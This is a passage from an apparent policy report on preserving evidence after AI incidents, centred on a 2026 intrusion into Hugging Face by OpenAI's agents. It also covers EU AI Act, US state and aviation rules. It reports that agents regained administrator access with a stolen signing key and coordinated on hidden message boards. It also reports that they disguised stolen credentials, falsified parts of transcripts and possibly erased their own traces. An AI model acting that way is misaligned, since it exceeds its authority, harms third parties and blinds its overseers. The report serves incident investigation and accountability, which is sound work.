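| Date | What OpenAI did | What happened to the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 July | Took a compromised server offline and preserved its storage | The server's files survived |
| 6 July | Switched to a newly installed server | The agents' messages disappeared from the live system |
| 7 July | Resumed testing | Agents soon began leaving new traces |
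| 20 July | Copied the agents' new messages, and preserved files from an outside account before removing them | Both survived, and the files linked the two companies' investigations |
| After the alert of 19 July | Reimaged machines and began rebuilding clusters | Unknown |
| 23 July | Locked down the weights of the research model's family | The weights survived |
| 29 July | Found and shut down one more checkpoint | It had stayed in use for six days after the others |

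### The server that failed on 4 July

The server was the Artifactory software store, which failed under the agents' heavy use. OpenAI took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials on 5 July. A newly installed server was running by 01:16 UTC on 6 July.

The agents had been leaving notes for each other in files on the old server. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), OpenAI said that the switch to the new server erased all of these notes. The preserved storage may still contain the notes, but OpenAI hasn't specified what it saved.

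Some record of the messages must have survived, because OpenAI later quoted one from 12 May. The quotation could have come from the old storage or from the transcript of the agent that wrote it. OpenAI also gave 20 April as the date an agent first wrote a file to the server, 91 days before the company connected its agents with the Hugging Face intrusion. A log with 90-day retention would have lost that entry the day before OpenAI made the connection.

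OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July. It acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or its significance, although an internal team had seen an agent using it in late May. On 8 July agents set up a new board on the new server.

The old server's storage was safe, but apparently nobody had examined it closely enough to work out what the agents had been doing. A developer could avoid this by requiring somebody to examine the preserved copy, as well as repair the server, before a test restarts.

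### The files that linked two investigations

On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said the company didn't know which model the agent used. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data was safe.

Two days later, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems. Nothing in the alert indicated a connection to Hugging Face. Responders traced the activity to the hacking tests and began stopping them about five and a half hours after the alert. They also found that agents had been storing material in an account on another company's platform, which OpenAI doesn't name.

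The files in that account were public and included working material for the attacks, so leaving them there would have been dangerous. OpenAI preserved the files and removed them from the account. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the preserved files and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its own investigation, which had also found the same outside account and the network name of OpenAI's software store.

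The credentials alone would have been weak evidence of a connection, because agents had found some Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, where other attackers could have found them too. The appearance of all three details in both companies' records was much less likely to be a coincidence. If OpenAI had deleted the files without copying them, it would have lost the clue that prompted the call, although Hugging Face might eventually have traced the server's name to OpenAI.

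OpenAI also copied the agents' new message board on 20 July. The copy contained about 20 million entries, of which 1.2 million were messages or pieces of files that agents had posted for each other.

During the clean-up that day, responders disabled 311 sections of the software store that agents had used for messages. Disabling a section stops its use but can leave its contents in place. Responders also deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and they terminated six of the agents' running workloads, which erased anything held only in memory.

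OpenAI's timeline shows that workloads and storage volumes created by agents were deleted at 17:11 UTC on 19 July, 26 minutes before responders began stopping the tests. OpenAI doesn't identify who deleted them. Responders may have been cleaning up early, or the agents may have been removing their own traces, and an investigator would treat those possibilities very differently.

### What the rebuilding may have destroyed

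OpenAI reimaged the machines it knew agents had compromised, replacing everything on their disks with a clean installation. It also began rebuilding a database, the storage systems and the whole cluster. Its report does not mention copying the disks or memory of these machines first.

OpenAI may still have made such copies. It had hired CrowdStrike, a security company that does forensic work, and few companies list every forensic step in a public report. But OpenAI does mention preserving the old server's storage and the outside account's files, so it is notable that it doesn't mention these copies.

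OpenAI evidently has detailed logs, since it dates the events of 19 July to the minute, but disk copies would still be useful. That day, agents obtained credentials belonging to the security monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used these credentials to alter anything. A disk copy would let investigators check, and might also contain deleted files or programs that no log recorded.

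The preservation demand from 15 state attorneys general probably came too late to help with these disks, since news of it came out about two weeks after the rebuilding began.

Hugging Face's public account also doesn't say whether the company copied its compromised machines before rebuilding them. Those machines made up roughly a third of its infrastructure, according to SANS's course description *SEC536*. The company's 16 July disclosure mentions outside forensic specialists and a report to law enforcement, but no copies. Either company could show whether it made copies by publishing a list of the machines it rebuilt, with the time and hash of any copy.

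### Old traces that a new test run reused

On 19 July, during a separate test, agents running on another internal model found material that earlier agents had left in the software store and used some of it to make themselves administrators again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported this reuse. According to OpenAI, the material was in a part of the store that anyone on the internal network could read without logging in.

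Some of it had probably been there since 13 July, when agents stole the key that the store used to sign administrator credentials. For those six days it was important evidence that the next intruder could also have used. If responders had recognised it, they could have copied the file to restricted storage, deleted the original and replaced the key. They would have had to replace the key because any agent that had already copied it could still use it.

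An ordinary intruder's leftover files are mainly dangerous if that intruder comes back. An AI developer may launch thousands of new agents into the same environment, many with the same task and similar behavior, so one of them is much more likely to find the files and work out how to use them. Developers therefore have good reason to search for leftover files before every restart, even if responders think they have fixed the original weakness.

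### Locking down the weights

By 23 July, OpenAI's staff reported that they had shut down everything running on the research model's family and locked down the weights. Two days later, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and of models derived from it. On 29 July, it found another, low-traffic checkpoint from the family and shut that down too.

A search for busy systems can easily miss a model that few people use. To find every copy quickly, a developer needs an up-to-date list of its checkpoints and where each one is stored.

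OpenAI moved the model family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began replacing the encryption keys. OpenAI's *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* (2026), a series of public updates, also describes the research model as deactivated, encrypted and closed to researchers. These steps protect the evidence well against theft and accidental deletion. OpenAI doesn't mention hashing the weights or giving the hashes to an outsider, so a regulator who asks for the model in two years may have to trust OpenAI that it hasn't changed.

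The lockdown also prevented Wijk and colleagues from questioning the research model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't question it either. This was a reasonable precaution in the first weeks, because the model had just helped break into another company. But it meant that investigators couldn't test what the model would have done if, for example, the message board had not existed.

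OpenAI searched transcripts of millions of past training and test runs and found that some of the behaviour behind the incident, such as probing the surrounding systems, had become more common during the research model's training. It also ran its automated reviewer, a model that checks risky actions before an agent takes them, on a set of transcripts from the incident, and found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. Both analyses depended on transcripts from long before anyone knew about the intrusion.

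### How Hugging Face reconstructed 17,600 actions

Hugging Face had no access to OpenAI's transcripts, but it obtained some of the agents' own logs. The agents had taken over an outside machine rented by a cloud company's customer and used it as a base for the attack. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's explanation that it retrieved the logs from this machine while trying to stop the intrusion.

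Hugging Face matched the logs with records from its own platform and published the result on 27 July in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). It covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. That total is a minimum, because Hugging Face recovered only some of the logs. According to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary on the blog of the technology company noze, 7,677 of the actions took place on 11 July.

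The recovery was partly luck, because neither company controlled the outside machine, which could have shut down and lost its logs at any time. Hugging Face would then still have had its platform records, but a much less complete account of what the agents had been trying to do.

Reading so many actions by hand would have taken days, so Hugging Face gave the logs to AI agents. Within hours, they put the events in order, listed the credentials the intruding agents had touched and separated real damage from decoys. The intruders had disguised much of their data, so a plain text search found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. Hugging Face found the rest by reproducing the method of disguise. If it had relied on the plain text search, it might have left the other stolen credentials in use.

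Investigators should therefore keep logs in their original form, including data that looks meaningless. A developer that cut long strings of apparently random characters from its logs before storing them would have deleted most of this evidence.

Hugging Face first tried commercial AI models for the analysis, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a model with publicly available weights, and ran it on its own machines, which also avoided sending the stolen credentials to an outside provider. Hugging Face advises others to choose and test such a model before they need it.

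The two companies' timelines mostly agree, but they differ on when agents first had full control of the outside machine. According to noze's summary, Hugging Face puts it at 04:01 UTC on 9 July. OpenAI's first confirmed case is at 11:34, more than seven hours later. OpenAI may have lacked the earlier records or counted only cases that met a stricter test, or the clocks could have been wrong. Readers of the published reports can't resolve the difference, but investigators probably could by comparing the original entries.

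### The outside investigators at OpenAI

Hugging Face and OpenAI each investigated the incident, in which both had an interest. OpenAI also invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to examine what the agents did and why. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits.

| Visit | Transcripts they received | How complete the evidence was |
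|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | Unclear, because they knew too little about how OpenAI had selected them |
| 5–6 August | No new set | About 30% of the activity in the attack |
| 15–16 August | 1,196, some of which they already had | Just over 90% of the message-board activity |

The first sets of transcripts came from searches for signs of the intrusion, which can miss agents that took part in less obvious ways. For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule and supplied the transcript of every agent that appeared to have used the main message board in the relevant week.

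Wijk and colleagues then tested the new set by picking 100 messages at random and trying to find the agent that had written each one. They found the exact action for 93 messages and a likely author for six more, but no author for the last. The method resembles Shah's comparison of the agent's log with the bank's records, but uses a random sample.

#### Missing times

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators that it didn't have enough time to reconstruct these. The agents had often seen the current time, for example in a website's reply, so Wijk and colleagues used these moments as fixed points and estimated the times in between.

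To test the method, they hid about 139,000 known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the known time and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. The test was also easier than real use because known times tend to occur close together. The method is accurate enough to show when hundreds of agents joined the attack, but it would be risky to rely on it to decide which of two agents acted first.

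OpenAI retrieved exact times for 20 actions so that the investigators could check their method for estimating times, so exact times existed for at least some actions. If OpenAI had saved exact times in the transcripts, nobody would have needed to estimate them.

#### Limits on scope and publication

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and to seven agreed questions. Nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later, and only one came from before the switch to the new server. OpenAI did not ask the investigators to check its own report or judge its response to the incident, and they didn't see the report before it was published.

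The cut-off date also made it harder to verify the evidence. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had regained administrator access to the server that held it. An agent with that access could have changed or deleted old messages. Wijk and colleagues consider this unlikely, since they saw agents try to edit or delete messages but never succeed. But they had no transcripts from 19 July, so they couldn't check the day when tampering would have been easiest.

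OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the published report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the private version, and removed some figures and details of methods. The investigators were free to describe the terms of their work, and they say they have noted any other removal that was important to their conclusions. The restricted period therefore seems a bigger loss to readers than the redactions.

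METR took no payment, though OpenAI gave the investigators free use of its models worth about $400,000. The investigators also admit that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their wording, but they stand by their conclusions. Proposals for independent investigators usually try to reduce this kind of dependence.

#### How far to trust the transcripts and the analysis

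Wijk and colleagues evaluated transcripts and found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of them. OpenAI reported the same day that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different logs, but readers have no way to tell.

The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, but the investigators found that it had missed a large amount of data and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The investigators found no case of it deliberately misleading them, but they couldn't rule this out.

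The investigators would have done better to also give at least a sample of the transcripts to an unrelated model, as Hugging Face did when it used GLM-5.2 on its own logs. OpenAI would have had to allow this, because the transcripts were confidential. Without AI, though, they could not have covered nearly as much material in six days.

### Traces on the public internet

The agents also left evidence in public, where outsiders could collect it without OpenAI's permission. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published on 25 September 2026 by a group of outside researchers, relies entirely on public information. The group describes behaviour that neither company had reported, including attempts by agents to remove traces of their work. It also published a redacted copy of its data so others can check its conclusions.

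Public traces are useful for checking a company's version of events, but only until someone removes them. OpenAI removed the files from the outside account on 20 July, with good reason, because they contained credentials. Researchers who hadn't already copied those files now depend on OpenAI to show them what it preserved.

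## Legal duties to preserve evidence, and who should hold it

OpenAI largely decided for itself what to preserve in July 2026, and few laws would have required it to keep more. The new AI laws in Europe and the United States mainly set deadlines for reporting incidents. Most of the legal pressure to keep evidence still comes from ordinary lawsuits.

### Article 73 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act is the European Union's main law on AI. Article 73 covers serious incidents involving "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run a power grid. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these outcomes:

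- a death or serious harm to somebody's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must report the incident as soon as it finds a causal link to the system or a reasonable likelihood of one. The European Commission's *Article 73*, the official text as amended in July 2026, also sets final deadlines, counted from the day the company becomes aware of the incident.

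| Type of incident | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a "widespread infringement" that harms people in several EU countries | 2 days |

A provider that doesn't yet know enough can send an incomplete report and finish it later.

These deadlines don't stop logs from expiring. If Article 73 applied to the payments case, the developer could report on day 60 and still be on time, even if its deletion schedule had destroyed another 15 days of logs since the discovery.

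Article 73(6) requires the provider, after reporting an incident, to investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. The provider must inform the competent authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that may affect later findings about the causes.

After an incident, a provider can copy logs and take snapshots freely, because copying doesn't alter the system. It can also make changes that affect the evidence, as long as it informs the authorities first, and it doesn't need their approval. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025), a law firm's summary, correctly describes the rule as a ban on making such changes without informing the authorities. The rule is commonly misread as a ban on any change to the system.

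If the developer wanted to roll the payments agent back to an earlier version, Brandt in the legal department could send the authority a short message identifying the agent, the change and the reason. The engineers could then make the change. They should take their snapshots before they do, although Article 73(6) doesn't require it.

It is less clear whether these rules cover emergency containment. Article 73(6) restricts investigations, and an engineer who withdraws the agent's permission to make payments is not really investigating. But the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) calls for notice of any change that could hamper the authorities' assessment. Its examples include software updates, configuration changes, overwritten training data and edited log files. An engineer who saves the old permission settings before changing them would have a good argument that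 the change did not hamper the assessment, because the authorities could still see how the agent was configured.

Article 73(6) also has gaps. The investigation it describes comes after the report, so it is unclear whether the rule covers a repair made in the hours before the report. Routine deletion under a schedule set months earlier does not seem to be part of an investigation, so a provider could let its logs expire and still comply.

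### The European rules on logs, and when they start

Article 12 of the AI Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, covers logs directly. Throughout its life, a high-risk system must be able to automatically record events relevant to spotting risks and monitoring the system. The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. It doesn't require other systems to log the full text that the model received, which is often what investigators need most.

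Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs for at least six months (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19*). Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use a system in their work (European Commission, *Article 26*). Both duties cover only logs under the company's control, and data protection law can override the minimum. In the payments case, keeping logs for six months would have preserved the log of the first payment until about day 180.

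A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The European Commission's draft interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours, the deployer takes over the duty to report.

Most of these duties are not yet binding. In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a guide by the law firm A&O Shearman, 2 August 2026 remained the starting date for all other rules not already in force. The table shows the position in December 2026.

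| Duty | Article | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Build high-risk systems so that they record events | 12 | Starts on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Keep the logs for six months | 19 and 26 | Same dates |
| Report serious incidents involving high-risk systems | 73 | Formally applies since 2 August 2026, but probably has no practical effect until the dates above |
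| Report serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | 55 | Applies since 2 August 2025 |

Sources disagree about when the duty to report under Article 73 of the AI Act starts. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026, while *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives December 2027 or August 2028. On the wording alone, the earlier date is right, because the amended timetable in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 73 is in Chapter IX. But the postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Until those rules apply, it is hard to see which company would have to report, so the central bank's dates seem right in practice.

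Even then, the rules will not cover many existing systems. Under the amendments in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date is generally covered only if its design later changes significantly. The bill-paying agent may not be high-risk, since paying invoices is not obviously among the listed uses.

The guidance on Article 73 also appears unfinished. The Commission was supposed to issue it by 2 August 2025, but published only a draft that September. The consultation ran until 7 November, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). Latvijas Banka, whose page reflects the July 2026 amendments, still lists the guidance as a draft. Several passages in the draft are blank placeholders, and its broad interpretation of what counts as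 altering a system could still change.

### General-purpose models and the AI Office

Article 55 of the EU AI Act already applies, and it contains the most important European duty for a company such as OpenAI. It requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (roughly the most capable ones) to track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has published a template for these reports and doesn't treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

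The details are in a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. Signatories have five days to make an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach, and they should keep the information they gather about a serious incident for at least five years. This retention provision is the closest Europe comes to a standing rule on incident evidence, but a company could comply by keeping a thorough file about the incident and still delete the model's weights.

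OpenAI disclosed the July 2026 incident to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. One difficulty is that the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. GPT-5.6 Sol was already public in July, but the research model was not. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from a test.

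*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their incidents: how many there had been, how they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. None of the reported questions is about what evidence the companies kept.

The July 2026 amendments let the AI Office order a company to retain all data and documents that the Office considers necessary for checking compliance with the Act. During an inspection, its officials can also enter business premises in the EU, copy records and seal them. These powers apply mainly to AI systems built by the same company that developed the underlying model, so they would cover the bill-paying agent. A company that ignores a retention order risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

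A retention order is much more useful for preserving evidence than Article 73, because it can stop routine deletion. But the AI Office has to know about the incident before it can issue one, and the order can't bring back logs that have already been deleted. The Office's right to enter premises also applies only within the EU, and many developers keep their staff and machines in the United States.

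### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its strictest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

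The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers a loss of control or a theft of weights that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. The unauthorised payments would almost certainly not qualify. The Hugging Face intrusion is harder to classify, because OpenAI's test was meant to provoke hacking but not an escape.

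New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one occurred. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

Neither law requires a developer to keep the logs, transcripts or weights connected with an incident. SB 53 requires developers that redact their published safety documents to keep the unredacted information for five years. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep detailed records of their safety tests for as long as the model was in use, plus five years. Such records could help investigators establish what a developer knew before an incident, but they would not record the model's actions during it.

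California's law could still protect evidence indirectly. Large developers must publish a safety framework that covers how they respond to critical safety incidents, and the state can fine them for breaking that framework. The law doesn't require developers to promise that they will suspend deletion within an hour of a serious alert, but if a developer put that promise in its framework, the state could enforce it.

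### Legal holds and penalties for destroying evidence

In American civil cases, the duty to preserve evidence begins when a company can reasonably expect a lawsuit, which may be well before anyone files one. The company then issues a legal hold covering the people and systems that have relevant material. In England, lawyers must similarly warn their clients, as soon as a lawsuit is contemplated, to keep relevant documents, including electronic ones that a routine schedule would otherwise delete.

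In the payments case, the duty would probably begin on day 45, when a customer reports the missing money. The developer would be unlikely to face a penalty for losing the logs of days 1 to 15, because they expired before it had any reason to expect a claim. If it let the logs for day 16 expire the next morning, it would be in a much weaker position.

Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a federal court act when a party has failed to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic evidence and the lost evidence cannot be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side's case, the judge can order measures to repair that harm. The harshest penalties require proof that the party intended to deprive the other side of the evidence. The judge can then tell the jury to assume the evidence was unfavourable to that party, or decide the whole case against it.

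An automatic deletion schedule does not excuse a company from preserving evidence, as Google found in its dispute with the games company Epic. Google automatically deleted many of its employees' internal chats after 24 hours and left it to the employees to decide which ones to save. The judge allowed the jury to infer that the deleted chats would have hurt Google's case, and Epic won in December 2023.

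Destroying records can also be a crime. Under US federal law, anyone who knowingly destroys or falsifies a record to obstruct a federal investigation faces up to 20 years in prison, even if the investigation hasn't started. This might apply to a manager who orders transcripts deleted before a regulator can ask for them, though it wouldn't apply to an engineer who carelessly restarts a server.

The main effect of a letter like the one 15 state attorneys general sent to OpenAI is that the recipient can no longer credibly claim it didn't expect a case. Such a letter is not a court order.

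### The order to keep ChatGPT conversations

A legal hold can conflict with a company's promise to delete its users' data. The clearest example so far is in the copyright lawsuits that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including logs that users had asked it to delete or that privacy laws might require it to delete.

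The publishers wanted to find out how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. They argued that people who used it to get around a paywall might be especially likely to delete their conversations. If so, an estimate based on the surviving logs would be too low.

OpenAI normally erased deleted conversations within 30 days. The order required it to keep them indefinitely, except for those of business and education customers and customers with agreements to store nothing. The company objected that this broke its promises to users. It stored the data separately and let only a small legal and security team open it. Some users asked to join the case to protect their privacy, but the judge refused. In June a district judge upheld the order.

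OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months, but it still had to keep what it had already saved. The publishers later obtained a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, which suggests that a narrower order might have met much of their need from the start.

The order also conflicted with European privacy law. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their data erased, with an exception for data needed for legal claims. That exception can cover particular conversations relevant to a case, but probably not the conversations of nearly every user. An American court order also doesn't by itself justify sending Europeans' data to the United States.

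An AI developer can reduce this conflict by limiting a hold to the affected agent, accounts and dates. Its privacy notice should also state that a legal hold can delay deletion, because the developer may be unable to keep a promise to erase everything after 30 days.

### Why developers usually keep their own evidence

Unlike a suspect whose phone the police have seized, AI developers nearly always keep the evidence about their own incidents, partly for good reasons.

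The developer can act within minutes because its on-call engineer already has the access needed to suspend deletion. An outsider would first need a contract, an account and an explanation of the system. METR and Redwood's investigators arrived at OpenAI ten days after the alert of 19 July 2026, and anything that existed only in memory had been lost well before then.

Engineers who built a system also know where its records are and what they mean. An outsider might not realise that a retired server holds the only copy of a routing log. The records may contain customers' bank details, working attack methods or unreleased research, and each extra copy of the weights gives thieves another target.

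These are strong reasons to let the developer collect the evidence, but weaker reasons to let it control the evidence afterwards. A developer that expects lawsuits benefits if damaging records disappear. It can also keep every record and still mislead outsiders by choosing which transcripts to show them. Even if the developer is honest, outsiders cannot confirm that it is.

Outside custody and outside investigation solve different parts of this problem. A sealed copy of the logs in a bank vault would make later tampering detectable, but it wouldn't make an investigation by the developer's own staff impartial. METR and Redwood were outside investigators, but they analysed evidence that remained in OpenAI's custody, on terms that OpenAI set.

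### The access METR asks for

Shortly after the Hugging Face incident, METR proposed that companies log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with outsiders leading or at least reviewing the investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from the major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

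METR wants such an investigation to establish which models and safeguards were involved, how the agent's reasoning developed, and whether it deceived people or colluded with other copies. METR says investigators should then look for the cause in the model's training and judge whether the planned repairs would remove it. Its list of the access investigators need is a good guide to what a developer has to preserve.

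| What investigators need to do | What the developer must have kept |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Weights, instructions, settings and tools |
| Reconstruct the incident | Complete transcripts, or the environment in which the agents ran |
| Interview staff | A list of who did what, and notes made at the time |
| Use an AI classifier to search the training data for similar behaviour | Training data, including records of the model's practice tasks |
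| Retrain without part of the data, to see whether the behaviour disappears | Training data, training code and suitable checkpoints |

METR says the last of these would help with an even more thorough investigation. It could be very expensive, because retraining a large model takes a lot of computing power. A developer might run the test on a smaller model, but the result might not hold for the original.

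METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests a narrower one to establish the basic facts sooner. A developer that keeps logs for only 30 days could lose evidence if it waited for the full investigation before suspending deletion. An outside investigator's first request should therefore be that the developer preserve evidence, even if the two sides are still negotiating access.

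The proposal depends on developers agreeing to it. In the EU, the AI Office can appoint independent experts and auditors to help monitor compliance for the systems it supervises. METR's list goes further because it would let outsiders run models that a developer may never have released.

### How air accident investigators handle it

Aviation is the best-known model for independent investigation. Under international rules, the purpose of an air accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) leads these investigations and determines the probable cause.

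After an accident, a US airline must preserve the wreckage and its records until the NTSB takes custody. Before then, people may disturb the wreckage only to rescue someone, protect it from further damage or protect the public. If they have to move something, they should where possible record its original position in sketches, notes and photographs. This rule deals with emergencies better than Article 73(6). A similar rule for AI would require an engineer to save a dangerous agent's state before stopping it where possible, but would let the engineer stop it at once where not.

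The NTSB needs the expertise of the companies involved, so it invites airlines and manufacturers to take part in its investigations and supply engineers. They can't send lawyers or anyone who also represents claimants or insurers. The NTSB's conclusions about the cause can't be used in lawsuits for damages, which makes companies somewhat less afraid to cooperate. The same approach could address AI developers' concern about expertise, with their engineers assisting an investigation that somebody else controls.

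But the NTSB can't recover records that have been overwritten or deleted. In January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. The cockpit voice recorder kept only the last two hours of sound, and nobody stopped it in time after the landing, so it recorded over the accident. Investigators also wanted footage from the Boeing factory where workers had removed the panel the previous September, but Boeing kept its video for only 30 days. Congress has since required voice recorders that keep 25 hours.

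The comparison with aviation has limits. An AI incident may stay secret unless the developer reports it, whereas a crash is hard to hide. There is also no standard recorder that every AI developer must install, as there is for aircraft. The NTSB investigates a small number of major accidents, while developers may have thousands of minor incidents a year. An AI version of the NTSB could cover only the most serious incidents, and it would need powers over evidence starting on the day of the incident.

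### Dividing custody between the developer and an outsider

Until such a body exists, developers can give up part of their control voluntarily.

| Arrangement | What it protects against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider holds only the hashes | Undetected changes after the hashes were sent | The developer can still lose or delete the evidence |
| An outsider holds an encrypted copy, and somebody else holds the key | Loss, deletion and undetected changes | The copy may have been incomplete from the start |
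| An outsider watches the collection | Selective copying | Anything that changed before the outsider arrived |
| A court or regulator takes a copy | Control by the developer | It takes time, and the authority has to keep the material secure |

Sending hashes to an outsider takes little effort and reveals very little about large files, so a developer has little excuse not to do it on the first day. Transcripts and logs are easy to move and would be impossible to replace, so giving the outsider a sealed copy of them is worth the extra work. For weights, the risk of theft is a good reason to keep the copy on the developer's premises, with an outsider holding the hashes and part of the key.

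When a custodian holds a sealed copy, its contract with the developer should list the events that release the key, such as a court order or a formal request from a regulator. If opening the copy required the developer's consent, the developer could refuse, and few developers will hand over a copy that the custodian can open alone. The contract should also forbid destroying the copy without the consent of someone other than the developer. The developer should pay several years' fees in advance so that it can't end the arrangement by stopping payment.

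The developer's law firm is a convenient custodian, but it isn't independent because it has to act in its client's interests. It may also argue that its report on the incident is confidential legal advice, although legal privilege doesn't normally cover the original logs. An auditor or a specialist escrow company is a better choice if it has no other large contracts with the developer.

In the payments case, Brandt could email the hashes to an auditor at 14:30 on day 45, soon after Shah exports the logs. An encrypted copy of the logs and document store could follow the next day, and the auditor could keep it without reading any invoices. The copy would come with a list of everything Shah couldn't collect. Without that list, the developer could later claim that the missing logs had never existed.
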